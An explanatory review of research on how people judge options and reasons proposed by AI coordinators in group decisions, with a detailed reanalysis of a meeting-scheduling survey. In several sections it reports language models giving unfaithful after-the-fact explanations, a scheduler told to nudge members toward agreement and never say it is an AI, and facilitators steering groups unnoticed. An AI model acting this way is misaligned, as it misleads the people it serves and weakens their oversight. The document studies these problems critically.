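# Human trust in AI-mediated group decisions: how people judge the options an AI proposes and the reasons it gives

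## What an AI coordinator does and what people are asked to judge

An AI coordinator is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help a group reach a decision. Some coordinators collect what each member wants and propose a choice, some write a statement that the whole group might sign, and some join the group's live discussion. Researchers who test them often ask people to rate how acceptable a proposal is, how confident they feel, and how fair the process seemed. Many of these ratings are favourable, but they may not show that a coordinator deserves trust, because the people giving them usually see only a small part of what the system did.

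Suppose a team of three has to meet for half an hour on Thursday. Mara, Tom and Ines each tell the coordinator in a private chat what they want. Mara will be at a clinic from noon and would rather her colleagues didn't know. Tom wants to keep the hours before eleven for his own work. Ines can do any time. The coordinator then posts two options, or possible decisions for the group, and gives a reason for each, usually by naming the people it suits and explaining how. The first option is 9:30, for Mara and Ines, because Mara likes to start early. The second is 1:30, for Tom and Ines, because Tom keeps his mornings free. The first reason is false, since Mara hates early starts, and the coordinator left out eleven o'clock, which would have suited everybody.

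The example is invented, but office software already does simple versions of the task. GadgetBond's *Google Chat adds one-click meeting scheduling with Gemini* (2026) describes a feature in which Google's model suggests meeting times and attendees within a chat.

### Three roles, and what a member can check in each

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Collective Decision-Making*, Papachristou, Yang and Hsu (2023) built a scheduler much like the one in the example. A language model talks with each member privately and summarizes the conversation as a short list of preferences. A second module reads all the lists and proposes options, each with the names of the members it satisfies and a list of reasons. A third module scores every option for every member, from 0 (meets none of the member's preferences) to 3 (meets all of them). The system keeps the option that satisfies the most members,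 breaks ties by average score, and returns to the members for another round.

Here, an option "satisfies" a member if it meets at least one of their preferences, so someone with five preferences counts as satisfied when only one is met. Mara can check whether she is free at 9:30 and whether the sentence about her is true, but she cannot check the sentence about Tom. That sentence refers to "mornings" when Tom meant only the hours before eleven, so she has no hint that a better time exists.

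In the second role, the coordinator writes a common statement. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on political and social questions in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each member writes a short opinion, for instance on lowering the voting age to 16. One model drafts perhaps 32 candidate group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice voting rule uses the predicted rankings to choose a winner or a short list. The members then rank the statements they receive, write critiques of the top one, and rank a set of revised versions.

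A member can compare the final statement with their own opinion and see whether their critique changed the statement. But a member who never sees the rankings predicted in the simulated election cannot tell whether the model predicted their own vote correctly, let alone whether it treated the other members fairly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. The term "AI mediator" covers both this system and the scheduler, since each takes input from members separately and writes something meant to be acceptable to all of them.

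An AI facilitator openly takes part in a live discussion by summarising, asking questions or prompting quiet members, and it leaves the choice to the group. Microsoft's Facilitator for Teams meetings, for example, keeps time, tracks the agenda and tags absent colleagues whose names keep coming up. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three strangers used text chat to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job. The system checked for new messages every ten seconds. When there was one, a language model scored three possible interventions (a summary, a nudge to someone quiet, an argument for a neglected alternative) from 0 to 100 for how much each would help, and the system posted the best one if it scored above 70. The system was not given the right answer.

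Members of such a group can scroll up and compare a summary with what people wrote, but they cannot see the discussion they would have had without the facilitator. If its summaries keep bringing back one person's proposal and the group moves toward it as a result, that is steering, a shift in the decision that the coordinator causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Nobody can reliably detect steering from within a single conversation, because doing so requires comparing many groups.

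The three roles are a simplification. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier systems into moderation (enforcing rules of conduct), facilitation, mediation and debating (contributing arguments). The paper's own system combines several of these. It posts counterarguments to the majority view, and in one version it also paraphrases a dissenting member's private messages and posts them as its own.

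### Several judgments that sound like one

Suppose the team settles on 9:30 and a researcher asks Mara to rate the result from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Her answers might look like this.

| Question | Mara's rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is 9:30 acceptable? | 4 | She can attend and still reach the clinic |
| Is the reason for it acceptable? | 1 | She does not like early starts |
| Did the coordinator consider your preferences? | 3 | The time fits, but perhaps by luck |
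| How confident are you that the group chose well? | 4 | She knows of no better time |
| How confident are you in using the coordinator again? | 2 | Next week it may propose 8:00 |
| Was the process fair? | 4 | Everyone had a private hearing |

The average is 3, which reflects neither of Mara's judgments. Her low mark for the reason also matters in practice, because her colleagues now believe something false about her, and a coordinator that works from the same mistake will go wrong on the first day when the early time and the convenient time differ. Tom could just as easily show the opposite pattern. He may find the reason for 1:30 roughly true and the reason for 9:30 none of his business, but still find losing his morning unacceptable.

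In this literature, an option or a reason is acceptable if people judge it good enough to go along with, even if it is nobody's favourite. Endorsing a common statement is a stronger judgment, because it means agreeing with the statement oneself. A member could well accept a statement as a decent summary of the group's position while disagreeing with half of it. "Confidence" has at least two meanings, as the table shows. Papachristou and colleagues, who surveyed employees about one made-up meeting, asked about confidence in using the system, not confidence that a decision is right.

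Procedural legitimacy is the perceived fairness of how a decision was made, regardless of what was decided. Its hardest test is losers' consent, which means that people who wanted a different decision still accept this one as legitimate. Mara's 4 for fairness is weak evidence of legitimacy because she got a time she could live with, and Tom's rating would be stronger evidence.

These distinctions matter because results on one measure can differ from results on another. Lee, Hwang and colleagues put 96 people into groups of four, with three members playing seniors and one a junior. When the junior could pass dissent to the AI for anonymous posting, juniors took a larger part in the discussion but felt less safe and less satisfied. Counting contributions alone would have made the system look like a success. Córdova and colleagues compared a facilitator that addressed the whole group with one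 that messaged each member privately. Members rated the shared facilitator significantly higher on seven of eight questions, even though both kinds of group found the right candidate equally often, in 26 cases out of 46.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Most of the ratings in the table concern one decision, but trust also covers decisions the system has not made yet. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and other machines, gives the classic definition. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they stand to lose something. Both conditions hold for Mara, who does not know how the coordinator handled her noon deadline and will miss an appointment if it got that wrong.

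Reliance is a behaviour, in this case adopting the AI's proposal. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, with trust as an attitude. Other factors can interfere at every link. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing in 1995, instead defined trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a paper on the two definitions, connects them by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. On that account, Mara could let the scheduler arrange lunch but not a disciplinary hearing, even if her opinion of it stayed the same, because she sees more risk in the hearing.

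Conversely, people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. This must happen often in groups. If Mara and Ines choose 9:30, Tom will turn up at 9:30, but his presence shows only that two colleagues outvoted him.

Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system run for 24 hours without intervening, until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who jeopardized the benefits of automatic controllers by rejecting them. Over-reliance means adopting a proposal that is wrong or does not serve the group. Appropriate reliance means adopting good proposals and rejecting bad ones. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers still disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance.

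### How researchers collect and compare these judgments

Most of the ratings use a five-point scale, with labels such as "strongly disagree" at 1, "neutral" at 3 and "strongly agree" at 5, and researchers average the answers. In group decisions, an average can hide one member's strong objection. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 have the same mean as ratings of 5, 5 and 1 (3.67), but the first group has a compromise that everyone can tolerate, while the second has two very happy members and one who may refuse to come.

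An average from a few dozen people is also imprecise, and a 95% confidence interval expresses how imprecise. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For a mean rating the usual formula is

mean ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of people, *s* measures how widely their answers spread (the standard deviation), and *t* is a multiplier close to 2. Say 45 people give a mean of 3.2 with a spread of 1.2. The margin is about 0.36, so the interval runs from 2.84 to 3.56. It includes 3, and the honest reading is that these people may well be neutral on average. Halving the margin would take about four times as many people. The interval covers only the luck of who took part. It gives no protection against a scenario that was unusually easy or a question that people misread.

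A comparison between two conditions needs its own interval, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the conditions differ. In the hiring experiment, 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator agreed on the right candidate (32.6%, interval 20.9 to 47.0), against 26 of 46 in each facilitated condition (56.5%, interval 42.2 to 69.8). These intervals overlap, but Córdova and colleagues also report the difference as an odds ratio of 2.69 (26/20 divided by 15/31), with an interval of 1.15 to 6.28. That interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, so the facilitator probably helped, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

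The claim that a facilitator helps rests on random assignment. Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned which facilitator each group got, if any, so keener or cleverer groups were no more likely to end up in one condition than another. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) instead had each group work under three conditions in random order. Participants could therefore compare conditions they had all experienced. The random order kept practice from favouring one condition, which matters because agreement rose gradually from round to round.

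Studies also differ in how real the decision is. In Papachristou and colleagues' study, employees read about a meeting and answered as the member the researchers had assigned to them. Because the researchers wrote the members' preferences, they knew whether a reason was true, but participants didn't lose a free morning or have to face a colleague afterwards. The hiring experiment was more realistic. Its candidates were fictional, but groups discussed them live, and each member earned a $1.50 bonus when the whole group chose correctly. Parisi and colleagues' study was the most realistic, since its groups influenced how $7,200 of actual donations was divided among nine charities. However, groups that agreed more got more say over the money, so people were rewarded for agreeing as well as for caring about the result.

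### Why a group is different from one person with an adviser

In much of the research on AI advice, one person judges advice from one AI. The task usually has a right answer, so the researcher can count how often the person follows good advice and resists bad advice. Group decisions differ from this setup in several ways.

Lee and See define trust in terms of an individual's goals, but the members of a group want different things. A coordinator that serves Mara's goals may work against Tom's, so it could deserve her trust but not his.

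Often there is no correct answer either. Córdova and colleagues designed their task to have one, the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings, and they note that many real decisions do not. No fact makes 9:30 or 1:30 the right time for a meeting. Calling a group's reliance excessive then requires some other standard, such as whether an available option would have served the members better. In the example, eleven o'clock would have served them better, but only someone who had read all three private chats could know that.

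Each member sees only part of what the AI was told. Some people who received private messages in the hiring experiment complained that the AI "had different responses for every group member." Lee, Hwang and colleagues' system deliberately kept the seniors from knowing whether an objection came from the AI or from the junior. Papachristou and colleagues worry that a member might use a private channel to give one wish extra weight by repeating it in different words, which the other members could not detect.

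Disclosing everything is not an easy fix, because people tell a coordinator things in confidence, and Papachristou and colleagues warn that the reasons it gives could reveal them. Sometimes a better reason is enough. "Mara is busy from noon" would have been true, kept the clinic private, and let Tom point out that eleven o'clock works.

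## Judging an option and its reason: the meeting-scheduling survey

To test their meeting scheduler, Papachristou and colleagues surveyed 45 Microsoft employees. Each participant read about a meeting between three people and rated two proposed times and the system's reasons for them. The ratings were mildly favourable on average. One of the four reasons counted against the time it accompanied, yet the participants best placed to notice this rated the reasons highest.

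The paper appeared in October 2025, but the materials date from 2023 and the system runs on GPT-3.5, a language model from the early days of ChatGPT. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people judge an AI's reasons than of how well AI can schedule a meeting.

### How the system arrives at an option

The scheduler runs several rounds of private chats, proposals and scoring. From the second round on, each chat begins with the current options and the reasons for them. If a member rejects them all, the model asks for at least one objection and an alternative. Papachristou and colleagues instruct the model to help the member agree with one of the options and never to mention that it is an AI assistant.

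The coordination module, which writes the proposals, may offer up to *K* options per round. The researchers set *K*, usually to two. The module may use only reasons that members have expressed. Its output format has no field for why an option does not work or what anyone would give up by accepting it.

The evaluation module scores options on a scale from 0 to 3. A 1 means that an option meets few of a member's preferences, and a 2 means that it meets at least half but not all. The paper's equations include the 0, but the printed instructions to the model start at 1. Some published average scores are below 1, so the calculation must have included zeros.

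The system counts satisfied members first and uses the average score only to break ties, so an option with a low average can win. If one time scores 3, 3 and 0 for the three members and another scores 1, 1 and 1, the system keeps the second because it satisfies all three members instead of two, even though its average is half as high.

The winner goes into the next round as the "decision candidate." The coordination module must list it again, along with up to *K* − 1 new options that satisfy at least as many members as it does. With *K* = 2, each new round adds one new option.

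Papachristou and colleagues first tried this on 120 simulated four-round meetings at an invented medical start-up, with language models playing the employees. In meetings of three people with two options per round, the final choice met at least one preference for 78% of members on average, compared with 58% for a version that stopped after one round. The average score was 1.73 out of 3. But language models also proposed the times and scored them, so the simulations couldn't establish whether people would find the options and reasons acceptable, which the survey was meant to find out.

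### One meeting, seen from three sides

The participants were paid volunteers, all US employees with experience of scheduling tools. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to play one of three invited members: Norma Fisher (14 people), Elizabeth Woods (13) or Theodore Mcgrath (18). In the scenario, an organizer called John Doe wants to meet all three for half an hour on February 16, 2023, to discuss customer success. Norma prefers mornings and sets her afternoons aside for deep work. Elizabeth prefers midday and keeps mornings and afternoons for focused work. Theodore takes meetings throughout the day. All three describe themselves as flexible.

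The system proposed 10 am for Norma and Theodore, and 2 pm for Norma and Elizabeth. Its reasons, slightly shortened, were these.

| Time | Member | Reason given | Does it support the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | Norma | She is available from 9 to noon | Yes |
| 10 am | Theodore | He is available all day | Yes |
| 2 pm | Norma | She prefers mornings and keeps afternoons for deep work | No, it is a reason against 2 pm |
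| 2 pm | Elizabeth | She prefers the middle of the day | Only if 2 pm is still the middle of the day |

Norma's 2 pm reason differs from the mistake about Mara in the earlier example, where the coordinator invented a liking for early starts. The sentence about Norma is true, so a program that checked each reason against the member's stated preferences would pass it. A reader has to ask whether the preference supports the proposed time to catch the problem.

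The design of the system may explain the mistake. The model had to give reasons in favour of 2 pm for everyone on the list and could use only the preferences Norma had expressed, so it may have copied her main one. Listing her might still be correct under the system's rule, which requires only one preference to be met. Norma is flexible and likes advance notice, and a 2 pm meeting is compatible with both.

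It is also odd that Theodore is missing from the 2 pm option, since he is free all day, and that the scheduler didn't offer 11:30, which would probably have been better than either proposal. A 30-minute meeting then would fit within Norma's available hours and be close to the middle of the day for Elizabeth, and Theodore can do any time.

Participants gave their ratings in three stages. First they saw the invitation, both options, the reasons and their own character's preferences, and rated how well the system had taken those preferences into account and whether the reasons were acceptable. Then they saw everyone's preferences, repeated both ratings, and rated whether the options reflected the preferences of the group as a whole. Finally they gave their general impressions of the system. Participants could spot the flaw in the 2 pm reason before seeing everyone's preferences, because the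 reason itself mentions both Norma's mornings and her afternoons.

### The ratings

The table gives the average ratings on the five-point scale, with the margins of their 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | All | Norma | Elizabeth | Theodore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System considers your preferences | 3.51 ± 0.35 | 3.64 ± 0.59 | 3.17 ± 0.73 | 3.67 ± 0.60 |
| Reasons are acceptable | 3.32 ± 0.37 | 3.36 ± 0.59 | 3.08 ± 0.80 | 3.44 ± 0.65 |
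| System considers your preferences (after seeing everyone's) | 3.54 ± 0.35 | 3.91 ± 0.60 | 3.67 ± 0.70 | 3.22 ± 0.59 |
| Reasons are acceptable (after seeing everyone's) | 3.46 ± 0.36 | 4.09 ± 0.53 | 3.50 ± 0.76 | 3.06 ± 0.59 |
| Options reflect the members' preferences | 3.07 ± 0.32 | 3.36 ± 0.66 | 3.08 ± 0.61 | 2.89 ± 0.55 |
| Confidence in using the system | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 4.09 ± 0.53 | 3.33 ± 0.75 | 3.22 ± 0.51 |

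For all participants together, two of the six intervals include the midpoint of 3, those for the initial rating of the reasons (2.95 to 3.69) and for whether the options reflect the members' preferences (2.75 to 3.39). Participants may well have been neutral on average on these two questions. The other four intervals lie above 3, but not by much. The interval for confidence, for example, is 3.16 to 3.82.

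The average rating of the reasons rose by 0.14 points, from 3.32 to 3.46, after participants saw everyone's preferences, and its interval no longer included 3. This doesn't establish that the extra information made the reasons more acceptable, because the table doesn't give an interval for how much each person's own rating changed.

The lowest average was for whether the coordinator's options reflected the preferences of the group, the question closest to the system's purpose. Participants were close to neutral on it (3.07), but fairly positive about how the coordinator had treated their own character (3.54). The two questions used different answer labels ("very good" to "very poor" and "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree"), so the averages aren't exactly comparable. Still, a mediator has done only part of its job if each member feels considered but doubts that it served the group.

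The favourable results also depend a lot on the participants who played Norma. Only two of the six intervals for that group include 3, compared with five for Theodore's group and all six for Elizabeth's.

### How many people answered

Two of the published averages do not fit the stated numbers of participants. If people give whole-number ratings, their average must be a whole number divided by the number of people. Norma's group is listed as 14 people with an average of 4.09, but 14 people would average 4.07 with a total of 57 and 4.14 with a total of 58. Eleven people with a total of 45 would average 4.09. Elizabeth's group is listed as 13 people with an average of 3.17, which is impossible for 13 people but possible for 12 with a total of 38. The average for Theodore's group is possible with the stated 18 people.

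All 24 averages in the table are consistent with counts of 11, 12 and 18 answers, 41 in total. These counts are calculated from the table, but Papachristou and colleagues report 45 responses throughout. Perhaps four people returned the survey without rating anything.

The discrepancy changes little for the overall results. If the researchers used 45 where they should have used 41, the overall margins would grow by about 5%, and the same two intervals would include 3. But the margins for Norma's group would grow by about a sixth, enough to bring 3 inside the interval around 3.64.

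The appendix lists the question about confidence as free text, but the results give it a numerical average like the others. Either the appendix contains an error or someone converted written answers into numbers, in which case the average depends on the rule they used.

### Norma's rising marks and Theodore's falling ones

In the corrected numbers, two of the three groups rated the reasons higher the second time. Norma's group added 8 points to its total, raising its average from 3.36 to 4.09, and Elizabeth's group added 5. Theodore's group, the largest, lost 7 points, and its average fell from 3.44 to 3.06. The net rise was 6 points across 41 people.

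Norma's group gave the reasons the highest rating in the survey, which is surprising because the reason they read contradicted their own character's wishes. They were also the most confident in using the system (4.09, against 3.33 and 3.22 for the other groups). This might suggest that people accept any reason that mentions them by name.

The survey can't support that conclusion, because participants gave a single rating to the reasons behind both options. The 10 am option suits Norma very well and comes with a sound reason, so a participant could have noticed the faulty 2 pm reason and still rated the set highly. Others may have read the 2 pm sentence as a frank note about what Norma would give up. Seeing that Elizabeth wanted a different part of the day could also have made a less convenient second option seem fair, particularly to the only member who appears in both. Some participants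 may also have skimmed, which experiments can test directly by giving people empty or wrong explanations.

Theodore's decline also has several possible explanations. His players may have resented that the system left him out of an option he could easily attend. Or they may have read the other members' reasons more critically because they had no stake in any particular time. Being left out cannot fully explain the decline, since the system left Elizabeth out of 10 am and her group's ratings rose. Unlike Theodore's omission, though, hers made sense, because she keeps her mornings free.

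The difference between the roles is probably not due to chance alone. After seeing everyone's preferences, Norma's group rated the reasons 1.03 points higher than Theodore's did, and a rough calculation from the published margins gives an interval of about 0.2 to 1.8 for that gap. Random assignment makes it unlikely that Norma's players were simply more generous people. However, this is the largest of many gaps in the table, and the largest gap tends to be an overestimate. Groups of 11 and 18 are too small to settle why the roles differ. A study could settle this by giving the same member the same proposed time with either a sound or a faulty reason, and asking about that reason separately.

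Participants also rated proposals before any decision was made, and Theodore could attend both times, so no one in the survey lost out. The fall in his group's ratings hints that being overlooked matters, but it is weak evidence about whether people accept a decision that goes against them.

### Two options or three

When asked how many options they would like a system to propose, 57% of participants chose three for a general case, and 64% chose three for a meeting of five. These percentages fit 42 or 44 answers but not 41 or 45, so the number of people answering probably varied by question. Papachristou and colleagues note that this preference conflicts with their simulations, in which two options worked best. They suggest that people like choice but don't realize that it makes consensus harder.

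The proposed mechanism is plausible. If three members have three options, each of which suits two of them, each member may favour a different option in the next round. The coordinator then has no reason to refine one rather than another. With two options, at least two of the three members must favour the same one if everyone picks a favourite.

The simulations only partly support the explanation. In meetings of five, the final choice satisfied 65% of members with two options per round, 56% with three and 60% with four. The intervals for two and three options overlap (58.5 to 72.0 and 51.3 to 61.7), and four options did slightly better than three, which would be unexpected if every added option made agreement harder. Papachristou and colleagues always kept the number of options below the number of members, so they never simulated three options for a meeting of three, the case that participants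 had just read about.

Participants may have had a good reason to want a third option. They had seen two, and one was doubtful for both of the people it supposedly suited. Someone who thinks a coordinator has missed a better time benefits from a longer list, even if it slows agreement. The answer choices might also have influenced the responses. They were "two", "three", and "four or more", so three was the middle choice and nobody could ask for a single recommendation.

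### What participants said was missing

The free-text comments are more specific than the ratings. Some participants wrote that other options could have suited more members than the ones the system proposed. The 11:30 slot suggests they were right in this scenario.

Others asked for negative reasons, meaning possible conflicts and how serious they are. For the 2 pm option, a negative reason could be "Norma would lose part of her afternoon for deep work". This uses the same fact as the system's reason but gives the group the information it needs. The existing format only allowed the model to present that fact as a point in favour.

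Participants also wanted some preferences to carry more weight than others. The evaluation module scores an option by how many preferences it meets, so a wish for a clear agenda could count as much as a request to keep an afternoon free. A better formula might not solve this, because the right weights are partly a matter of judgment. *Togedule* (Song, Ashktorab and Malone, 2025), a scheduling tool that uses GPT-4, lets the organizer choose among several recommendations based on different weightings. Some always put an important attendee first, and others favour overall attendance.

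Papachristou and colleagues found that participants interpreted the same preferences and reasons differently, and so disagreed about whether an option satisfied a member. For example, Elizabeth's reason is fine if 2 pm counts as the middle of the day. A participant who counts 2 pm as afternoon would think the system had scheduled a meeting in her focus time and described it as good for her. An average rating of the reasons combines ratings based on these different interpretations.

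Participants also asked the system to account for time zones and remote or in-person work, learn from members' earlier behaviour, and keep sensitive preferences from colleagues. They wanted it to consider people's actual availability too, but GPT-3.5 performed worse when Papachristou and colleagues gave it the members' availability in mathematical form. GPT-3.5 is a 2023 model, so this result may not hold for the models of 2026.

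### How strong is "strong performance"?

The ratings alone make it hard to accept Papachristou and colleagues' conclusion that the system performs strongly at both aggregating preferences and reasoning about them. The most direct question about aggregation scored 3.07, with an interval that extended to both sides of neutral, and the system's reasons scored 3.32 and then 3.46. The paper describes such scores as "above average," meaning 3 or higher on the scale. Participants had no other scheduler to compare, so the phrase does not mean that the system was better than the average scheduler, human or otherwise.

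The most serious weakness of the design is that no comparison group saw reasons written by a person, or deliberately poor ones. The score of 3.46 is therefore difficult to interpret. It could be a good score for a set of reasons that included a plainly faulty one, or it could be what employees give to any polite sentence that looks relevant.

In Song and colleagues' experiment, eighteen people acted as organizers and chose meeting times with Togedule, with a shared calendar, and with only the attendees' written messages. Nearly nine in ten agreed that Togedule was useful for the decision. Outside raters then judged the chosen times, and a decision counted as good if its rating was above the average. Of the decisions made with Togedule, 72% were good, compared with 22% with the calendar and 61% with written messages alone. The difference between Togedule and written messages was not statistically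 significant. These percentages deserve some caution, because they imply 28 good decisions in total, while the paper elsewhere counts 33. Asking people only whether they found Togedule useful would not have shown how well they did without it.

The reliance on one scenario is nearly as limiting, because a group with different conflicts might have produced quite different ratings. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), in which 284 people assessed recommendations for groups, supports this worry. The rule for combining members' preferences had no overall effect on perceived fairness, but its effect depended significantly on how the group's preferences were arranged.

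Participants also never chatted with the system, so they could not tell whether it would understand them. Their answers about confidence in using it were therefore predictions based on two sample proposals. The choice of participants may have raised the ratings as well. They worked for the company that built the system and had volunteered for the study, and people with little interest in AI schedulers would have been less likely to volunteer. Randomly assigning participants to roles does not correct for this kind of selection.

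The survey tested some of the system's weakest output, because both options came from the first round, before any member could object. In the simulations, the later rounds brought most of the improvement, and a real Norma could have told the system that 2 pm was a poor fit. People who used the system for all four rounds might have rated the result higher, or lower if they grew tired of a chat that kept steering them towards agreement.

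In a plain-language summary from October 2025, Papachristou and colleagues make stronger claims than they do in the paper. They credit the system with greater fairness among members and transparent reasoning, and describe language models as potential "neutral facilitators." The survey included no questions about fairness. The simulations did measure how evenly the chosen option served the members, but the researchers call the trend over successive rounds inconclusive. In meetings of four, the full system's choices served members, if anything, less evenly than those of a version with no chat and a single round.

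Whether the system is neutral depends on its instructions. When it is also given information about who works for whom, Papachristou and colleagues tell the model to prefer times that suit both members and their managers. That may be sensible in a company, but it is a policy about whose wishes count, and the reasons shown to members need not mention it. Norma's preferences match those of the chief executive in the paper's example data word for word. If the survey's options came from this version of the system, her rank could be part of the reason both options include her.

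A reason that seems to make a system's choice transparent may not describe how the system chose. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) found this with four other language models that made recommendations for fictional groups. The models' choices tended to resemble a simple sum of everyone's ratings, but their explanations often brought in other considerations, such as similarity between users or the diversity of the list.

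Newer tests measure the quality of the schedule without asking anyone's opinion. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses 216 scheduling scenarios. In half of them, some constraints stay private until the model asks about them. One of its measures is the share of invitees who can attend at the final time. In the survey, 10 am and 2 pm would have scored the same on this measure because everyone was flexible. *CalBench* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing the result with the best schedule that a program with full information can find. With such a benchmark for their scenario, Papachristou and colleagues could have checked whether participants who rated the options highly were rating good options or had just not thought of 11:30.

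## What makes a reason acceptable

People can accept a reason for an option even if the reason is false, doesn't support the option, or played no part in the AI coordinator's choice. In one experiment, people rated a language model's explanations of wrong answers almost exactly as highly as its explanations of right ones. In a group, a reason detailed enough to check may also reveal what someone said in private.

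### Four properties of a reason

A fully good reason accurately reflects what the member said. It supports the option, meaning it would count in the option's favour if true. It is also the reason the system actually used, and it persuades the people who read it.

A reason can have any one of these four properties without the other three. Suppose the coordinator proposes 9:30 to Mara, Tom and Ines only because 9:30 is the first slot on its list. Each reason below has just one of the properties.

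| Reason given for 9:30 | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom works alone before eleven" | It is true to what Tom said | It counts against 9:30, played no part in the choice and convinces nobody |
| "Ines is free only before ten" | It would support 9:30 | Ines said she could do any time, and her colleagues know it |
| "9:30 came first on the list" | The system used it | It reports nobody's wishes, gives 9:30 no advantage and convinces nobody |
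| "Tom asked us to find a time" | It persuades colleagues in a hurry | Tom never asked, and the request would fit any other time equally well |

The first reason is close to the faulty 2 pm reason in the scheduling survey.

Ines can reject the second reason at once because it is about her, but someone who didn't know her calendar would have to ask. Anyone who understands the reason and the option can judge whether the reason supports the option. Nobody can tell from the wording which reason the system used. To find out, someone would have to change a member's stated preferences, run the system again and see whether it still ranked 9:30 first, which members can rarely do. Members do know whether a reason has persuaded them, and that is mostly what researchers learn when they ask members whether the reason is acceptable.

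*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a language model's statements about its own answer do not describe how it produced that answer. The paper calls these statements "exoplanations" and says that presenting them to users who expect a real explanation is deceptive design.

The group recommendations in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* show a milder mismatch. One of the four models, Gemma3, produced lists that matched the items with the highest single rating slightly better than those with the highest total. For 25 items, the scores were 0.95 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match and a random list gets about 0.67. Yet 74% of its explanations mentioned averaging, which here gives the same list as ranking by total. Averaging still describes most of the list fairly well. Llama 3.1's explanations were often too vague to be wrong. With 25 items, 76%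 of them cited popularity without defining it, in phrases such as "well-liked by the group."

### Reasons that carry no information

A reason can persuade people without telling them anything new. The classic evidence is an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which a person asked to go ahead of people using a copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. A real reason ("because I'm in a rush") raised the share to 94%, and an empty one ("because I have to make copies") raised it to 93%. With twenty pages, the empty reason no longer helped. 24% agreed when given it, the same share as with no reason, while 42% agreed when given the real one.

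Langer and her colleagues called the empty reason "placebic." As *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises their account, people notice when a reason is missing but consider a reason's content carefully only if something prompts them to. The larger favour was such a prompt. By analogy, group members might accept a weak reason for a routine meeting but examine the same reason closely when a promotion or a free weekend depends on the decision.

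Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people tried a prototype that recommended food with real explanations, placebic ones or none. Placebic explanations produced similar levels of trust to real ones. But with about ten people per version, the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference, so it is weak evidence that the two work equally well.

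Explanations do not always increase trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Some participants saw explanations that reflected how the classifier worked, some saw random ones and some saw none. Adding an explanation lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. It made no difference for one that was right 3% of the time, which people distrusted anyway. Those participants labelled the items themselves, so they could recognise a bad prediction. A group that accepts an AI's proposal to meet at 9:30 cannot check it in the same way, because it never finds out that 11:00 would have suited everyone.

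People are also more critical when they can compare responses. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a language model's response regardless of the type of explanation it gave, but false explanations reduced their trust when they ranked several responses side by side. People might therefore read more carefully if a coordinator posts two competing reasons for the same option instead of a single polished one.

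### Explanations of right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on language models. The researchers asked 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI called Theta. The eight answers each participant saw covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Participants weren't told that Theta was right only half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, which made it hard to judge Theta's answers from memory.

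The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and how they rated its justification from 1 to 7.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Justification rating, right | Justification rating, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
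| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The ratings in the second row matter most for research on AI coordinators. On average, participants rated the justifications for wrong answers almost the same as those for right answers. If a coordinator's reasons received an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, researchers could therefore infer very little about the quality of its options.

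Kim and colleagues set Theta's answer first and then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, why it was correct, so none of these explanations was the reason behind the answer. They worded the question the same way for right and wrong answers, and ChatGPT gave arguments for both. A coordinator that picks a time first and then writes its reasons works in much the same order.

Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11 points when it was right and by less than 5 when it was wrong, so average accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. The gain would probably be larger with a more reliable system. The harm occurs when the system is wrong, and the reader gets no warning of when that is.

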